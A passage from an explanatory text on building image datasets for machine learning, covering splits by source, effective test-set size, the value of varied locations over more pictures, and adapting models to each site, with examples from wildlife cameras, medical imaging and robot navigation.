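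Ferentinos's dataset mixed field and laboratory pictures, but 46 of its 58 classes had pictures from only one of these settings. A better plan is to balance the classes across sources, as in Zech and colleagues' training set with equal pneumonia rates at two hospitals. Their model's performance hardly dropped at a third hospital.

Photographing every product in every shop still leaves a bias if the photographer takes all the soup pictures in the morning and all the coffee pictures at dusk, because the light then differs by product. Shuffling the order of the shots prevents this. ObjectNet went further, assigning backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints at random.

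Controlling the source by taking every picture with one phone prevents the model from using the phone as a clue to the product, but the model also never learns how other phones change colours. Randomising avoids this drawback, so control is better suited to conditions that will also be fixed in use, such as the camera above a checkout counter.

Some categories are themselves kinds of place, so they cannot each be photographed in the same set of places. *Places in the Wild* (2026) describes 67,574 photographs of 260 kinds of scene, such as subway platforms. The photographers used a levelled tripod at about the same height everywhere, so a model can infer little about the category from the camera's position. They aimed for at least three separate locations per category and averaged 3.11, but some categories have only one. For those, no way of splitting the images can show whether a model has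 learned the category or only that location.

### Keeping records and choosing the split

Splitting images by source requires a record of where each picture came from. Useful details include the place, device, date and session, and which individual leaf, packet or patient the picture shows, and these can be impossible to recover later. For *Fighting the scanner effect in brain MRI segmentation* (2022), Svanera, Signoroni and colleagues assembled almost 27,000 brain scans from open repositories, but they could not always find out which scanners had produced them or how many different people they showed.

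The right split depends on where the model will be used. A model meant for new shops needs to be tested on pictures from shops absent from training, while one that will stay in the same shops needs to be tested on pictures from later dates. *Global Wheat Head Dataset 2021* (2021) divides its pictures into 47 groups and lists the place, date, type of vehicle and growth stage for each. Two of the groups come from Baima in China, a week apart. Putting one in training and the other in the test set would measure performance a week later rather than in a new place. The dataset also includes no more than one new picture from each small plot, which avoids near-copies.

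Splitting images by source used to be uncommon. According to the survey *Deep learning in agriculture* (2018), 27 of 40 papers changed nothing between the training and test data. Wildlife researchers adopted the practice earlier than most. *The iWildCam 2021 Competition Dataset* (2021) notes that all four yearly competitions up to then had split their images by camera location.

Schneider, Greenberg and colleagues (2020), in *Three critical factors affecting automated image species recognition performance for camera traps*, split 47,279 pictures from 36 locations in Canadian parks both randomly and by location. Their best network scored 95.6% with the random split and 68.7% when the test locations were absent from training.

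Unfamiliar backgrounds account for only part of the 27-point difference. The cameras took pictures in groups of five, one second apart, so the random split put near-copies in both the training and test sets. Some species also appeared at only a few locations, and a network could not identify a species if all its locations were in the test set. Schneider and colleagues divided the locations into five parts and tested on each in turn, so that the results depended less on any one choice of test locations.

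Testing on each source in turn works less well when there are few sources. *A Multi-Center Dataset and Benchmark for SYNTAX Segmentation of Coronary Angiograms* (2026) uses each hospital's X-ray images of the heart's arteries once as the test set. The hospitals have different numbers of images, so the amount of training data also changes with each test, and one hospital has only 11 images. A poor score for a hospital could therefore reflect unfamiliar images, less training data or chance.

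Records of where each image came from can show that a dataset does not test models on new sources. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of web pictures of data-centre hardware, only 4 of 9,761 scored test images come from a website with no labelled training images. *E-Waste-Bench* still checks whether the model does better on websites that supplied more training images, by comparing accuracy on groups of websites with the accuracy predicted from their mix of categories alone. Accuracy was 60.3% on websites with fewer than 100 training images, against a predicted 60.7%, and 62.0% on those with at least 10,000, against a predicted 66.1%. More training images from a website apparently did not improve accuracy on that website, but this is little evidence about websites the model has never seen.

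Results for each source are worth publishing alongside the average. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) gives an example with two rules. One is wrong 30% of the time everywhere, while the other is never wrong in half the places and wrong 50% of the time in the rest. Ordinary training selects the second rule because its average error is 25%. Accuracy can vary even more between real places. The wildlife model in *Improving the accessibility and transferability of machine learning algorithms* was trained on 3 million pictures, yet its accuracy on outside datasets ranged from 36% to 91%.

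### How many independent pictures a test set contains

Like leaf pictures from one field, photographs from one shop are worth fewer independent ones than their number suggests. The same formula extends to a test set from several shops. With n photographs in total, m from each shop, and a correlation of ρ between the model's errors on two photographs from the same shop, the effective size is

$$n_{\mathrm{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

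The table uses 1,000 photographs and ρ = 0.3. The last column gives the approximate 95% margin of error for a model that averages 80% accuracy.

| Shops | Photographs per shop | Effective size | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 3 | Unknown |
| 20 | 50 | 64 | ±10 points |
| 200 | 5 | 455 | ±4 points |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | ±2.5 points |

Even the figure of 3 for a single shop depends on a value of ρ taken from elsewhere, because measuring how much shops differ requires more than one shop. Extra photographs from the same shops soon stop helping. With 20 shops, the effective size can never exceed 20/0.3, or about 67, however many photographs each shop supplies.

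A correlation of 0.3 is rather high. At 80% average accuracy, it implies a standard deviation of about 22 points in accuracy between shops. The results of Schneider and colleagues suggest a lower correlation for camera traps. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 5.7 points across their five test sets, each with about seven locations. If every location counts equally, the standard deviation between single locations is about 15 points, and the correlation is about 0.1. Their 47,279 pictures would then measure accuracy at new locations only as precisely as about 360 independent pictures. This estimate is crude because the locations contributed unequal numbers of pictures.

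Visiting more shops costs more than taking more photographs in one. If a visit costs c_shop and each labelled photograph costs c_photo, the number per shop that gives the smallest margin of error for a fixed budget is

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_{\mathrm{shop}}}{c_{\mathrm{photo}}}\cdot\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

If a visit costs $50, a photograph costs 50 cents and ρ = 0.3, this gives 15 photographs per shop. Taking 50 photographs in each of 20 shops would cost $1,500. The same money pays for 15 photographs in each of 26 shops, which raises the effective size from 64 to 75 with fewer than half as many photographs.

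These formulas apply to measuring accuracy, not to training. Fifty photographs of a tin in one shop do little to improve an estimate of a model's accuracy elsewhere, but a model may still learn from them what the tin looks like from different sides.

### More places or more pictures for training

Early advice to ecologists was mostly about how many images to collect. *How many images do I need?* (2020) reports that accuracy rises with the logarithm of the number of training images, so each tenfold increase improves accuracy by about the same amount. Schneider and colleagues suggested about 1,000 images per species, but that figure applies to cameras already represented in the training data. For new cameras, Beery, Van Horn and Perona had found little benefit from more images or more training locations, though they had only ten locations to train on.

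To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, an experiment has to hold the number of pictures fixed. Madan, Li and colleagues (2022) did this with computer-generated rooms in *Improving generalization by mimicking the human visual diet*. They made five sets each of lighting conditions, surface materials and viewpoints. For each kind of change, they trained a network on one to four sets and tested it on the fifth.

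| What changed in the test | Accuracy, one training set | Accuracy, four training sets |
|---|---|---|
| Lighting | 85% | 94% |
| Materials | 64% | 89% |
| Viewpoint | 63% | 73% |

Both columns used the same number of training pictures, so the gains came from variety alone. Viewpoint remained difficult even with four sets. A second collection, made by altering photographs of real objects, showed the same pattern.

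Svanera and colleagues applied the idea to a network that outlines structures in brain scans. They had thousands of scans from some datasets but trained on only 1,049, about 15 from each of 70 datasets. They found no significant difference in performance between sites included in training and new sites. However, most of the reference outlines came from an existing program, so the result largely shows that the network's outlines matched that program's equally well at both groups of sites.

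The largest recent experiment was on robots that steer by camera, not on classification. *Data Scaling for Navigation in Unknown Environments* (Suomela, Takahata and colleagues, 2026) trained 21 versions of a control program on recordings of people driving pavement robots. It varied the number of locations and the hours of driving from each, then tested the programs in China, Kenya, Mauritius and Botswana.

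More hours from the same locations made almost no difference, and the benefit seemed to have run out by two hours per location. With the total held at 128 hours, spreading it over more locations reduced failures. The fitted curve was

$$\text{failure rate}\propto(\text{number of locations})^{-0.229}$$

Doubling the number of locations therefore cuts failures by about 15%. The same curve implies that adding locations reliably reduces failures, but that halving failures takes about 20 times as many locations. The exponent is uncertain because all the test drives took place in four locations. Programs trained on eight locations also did unexpectedly badly because the robots got stuck spinning in circles in Kenya.

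Medical scans provide some counter-evidence. *Deep Learning-Based Diffusion MRI Tractography* (2025), which traces nerve fibres in the brain, compares training on 20 people from six sites with training on 20 from one. On the other five sites, the six-site model scored 64.9% for overlap with the correct answer and the single-site model scored 63.1%. The six-site model also scored 1.7 points higher on the single site itself, so the small gain may have little to do with unfamiliar scanners. In *Domain generalization in deep learning for contrast-enhanced imaging* (2021), training on scans from more hospitals improved the outlining of heart scans, but only when the researchers did not artificially vary the training images.

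These tasks may need less variety because every scan contains the same organ, so recognising the hospital does not reveal the answer. Artificial changes in contrast can also imitate many differences between scanners, but they cannot produce a different shelf or a new stove design. Theory offers little practical guidance so far. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) derives how many pictures are needed per source, depending on the number of sources, but does not test the prediction.

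### The case against representative image datasets

Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that careful planning can make a collection representative. Dataset builders usually choose the categories, set a number of pictures for each, and take whatever is easiest to find. Statisticians call this a quota sample. It can match the world on the properties the builder thought of and still differ on others. The statistician Jerzy Neyman found this in a hand-picked sample of Italian towns, which gave poor results for properties that nobody had controlled.

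Collecting more pictures from the same source does not remove the bias. If a model is right on 90% of web pictures and 70% of shoppers' pictures, testing it on a million web pictures will give an accuracy of 90% with a tiny margin of error. Goldman and Tsotsos cite a survey in which a non-random sample of 250,000 people was as informative as a random sample of 10.

They express the problem with a formula for the expected squared error of the measured accuracy:

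$$\mathrm{MSE}=\mathbb{E}[r^2]\cdot\frac{N-1}{n}\Bigl(1-\frac{n}{N}\Bigr)\sigma^2$$

N is the number of all possible pictures, n is the number in the dataset, and σ² is the variance of the model's success from one picture to another. The correlation r measures whether pictures in the dataset tend to be easier or harder than others. If r is 0.1, a dataset with half of all possible pictures is only as informative as 100 pictures chosen at random.

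Real datasets contain a far smaller share, so r cannot be as high as 0.1. For a billion pictures out of 10²⁰, its largest possible value is about three millionths. Even a correlation that small would make the estimate worthless, and nobody can calculate r from the dataset alone.

The argument is correct for a collection meant to represent all photographs of household objects, but it is weaker once a developer states where the model will be used. Suppose a chain with 400 shops wants customers to identify products with their phones. Nobody can list every photograph that customers might take, but the chain can list its shops, opening hours and shelves. It can pick 40 shops at random, then pick 25 random combinations of time and shelf in each. With ρ = 0.3, those 1,000 photographs have an effective sample size of about 122, and the margin of error at 80% accuracy is about seven percentage points.

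The chain still has to assume that its testers hold their phones as customers do and that next year's packets will be no harder to recognise, but these assumptions are much narrower than the ones Goldman and Tsotsos attack. Their argument covers only uses that require proof of a very low failure rate, and it remains strong there. To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 pictures, a developer must test it on about 30,000 independent pictures and find no errors.

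Stating a dataset's intended use also makes its gaps easier to see. *Farmland Extent and Visible Boundary Mapping from 1 m NAIP Imagery* (2026) acknowledges that its aerial scenes were chosen for varied landscapes and are not a random sample of the continent. It suggests holding out whole regions or years for a broader test.

### Paying for more places or adapting to each one

Remote places often cost more to reach, which tempts developers to collect many cheap examples nearby. *Mapping on a Budget* (Betti, Sanni and colleagues, 2025) studies this trade-off for models that predict ground conditions from satellite images. Its motivating example is Togo, where the agriculture ministry surveys about 2,000 households a year and has a small budget to add more.

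One study tested whether the size of a training set predicts the resulting model's performance, using population density in the United States. Among random samples, the ranking by size almost perfectly matched the ranking by performance (a correlation of 0.96). When the comparison also included clustered samples and samples from mostly urban areas, the correlation fell to 0.38. Using a score that also rewarded coverage of different kinds of land raised it to 0.54.

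The part of that score that rewards coverage is

$$-\sum_g \gamma_g\, n_g^{-1/2}$$

where γ_g is the share of the target area that belongs to group g and n_g is the number of examples from it. Suppose two regions are equally large, and a developer has 100 examples from the nearer one and 4 from the remote one. Adding 12 remote examples raises the score by 0.125, while adding 300 nearby ones raises it by 0.025. The remote examples could cost many times as much each and still be the better purchase. The score is only a stand-in for accuracy, but it captures the diminishing value of near-repeats.

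Instead of covering more places, developers can adapt a general model with pictures from each place where it will be used. In 2019, Beery and colleagues proposed an early version of this approach that combined a general animal detector with a classifier trained on a small labelled set from the new region. *Real-World Federated Learning in Radiology* (2024) reports that a hospital gains most by starting from a model trained at other hospitals and then specialising it locally.

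Training only on local images works less well than training on varied ones. Suomela and colleagues trained one program for each test location on 25 hours of local driving. These programs tended to repeat the route in their training data regardless of where the robot was supposed to go, and one drove only straight ahead. The local programs required 1.86 human interventions per 100 metres, compared with 0.86 for the general program, which was trained without local data. Adding the local recordings to the general program's training data lowered its rate to 0.67 and almost doubled the average distance before the first failure, from 64 to 123 metres.

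Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026) found in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition* that adaptation can also do harm. They tested BioCLIP 2, a model trained on pictures of a very wide range of species, on pictures from 546 wildlife cameras. Without adaptation, it scored above 90% at 161 cameras but between 50 and 80% at 162 others. They then adapted it at 20 cameras, using all the labelled pictures up to a given date and testing on the next period, usually a month.

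| Model | Average accuracy at 20 cameras |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 75.8% |
| Ordinary retraining on past pictures | 53.2% |
| Careful retraining on past pictures | 82.2% |
| Careful retraining on pictures from all periods | 90.4% |

Ordinary retraining failed partly because two species typically supply about 71% of a camera's pictures, so the model gets worse at recognizing the rare ones. The accuracy score gives every species equal weight, so a loss of accuracy on a rare species lowers it as much as the same loss on a common one. The careful version of retraining changes only a few added parameters and corrects the loss function for how common each species is. The last row uses pictures from the future, so it is an upper limit that no user could reach.

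Careful retraining raised accuracy by an average of 6.4 points, but the gains were uneven. At the eight cameras where the unadapted model did worst, accuracy rose from about 64% to 80%. At the other twelve, average accuracy did not improve, and it fell at five cameras. Adapting the model to every camera would therefore waste much of the labelling effort.

Which option is cheaper depends mainly on how many places will use the model. The owner of a single orchard can label pictures taken there, and may need to do so again as the seasons change. The developer of a public phone app cannot do this for every kitchen, and so has to pay for varied images at the start. For a few dozen fixed cameras, it is probably sensible to start with a broad model and adapt it only where it performs badly.

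Finding those places also requires some labelled local pictures. Jeon and colleagues tried to predict accuracy from the model's own confidence, but this relationship did not hold for many cameras. Their simple methods for deciding whether an update would help did no better than guessing.
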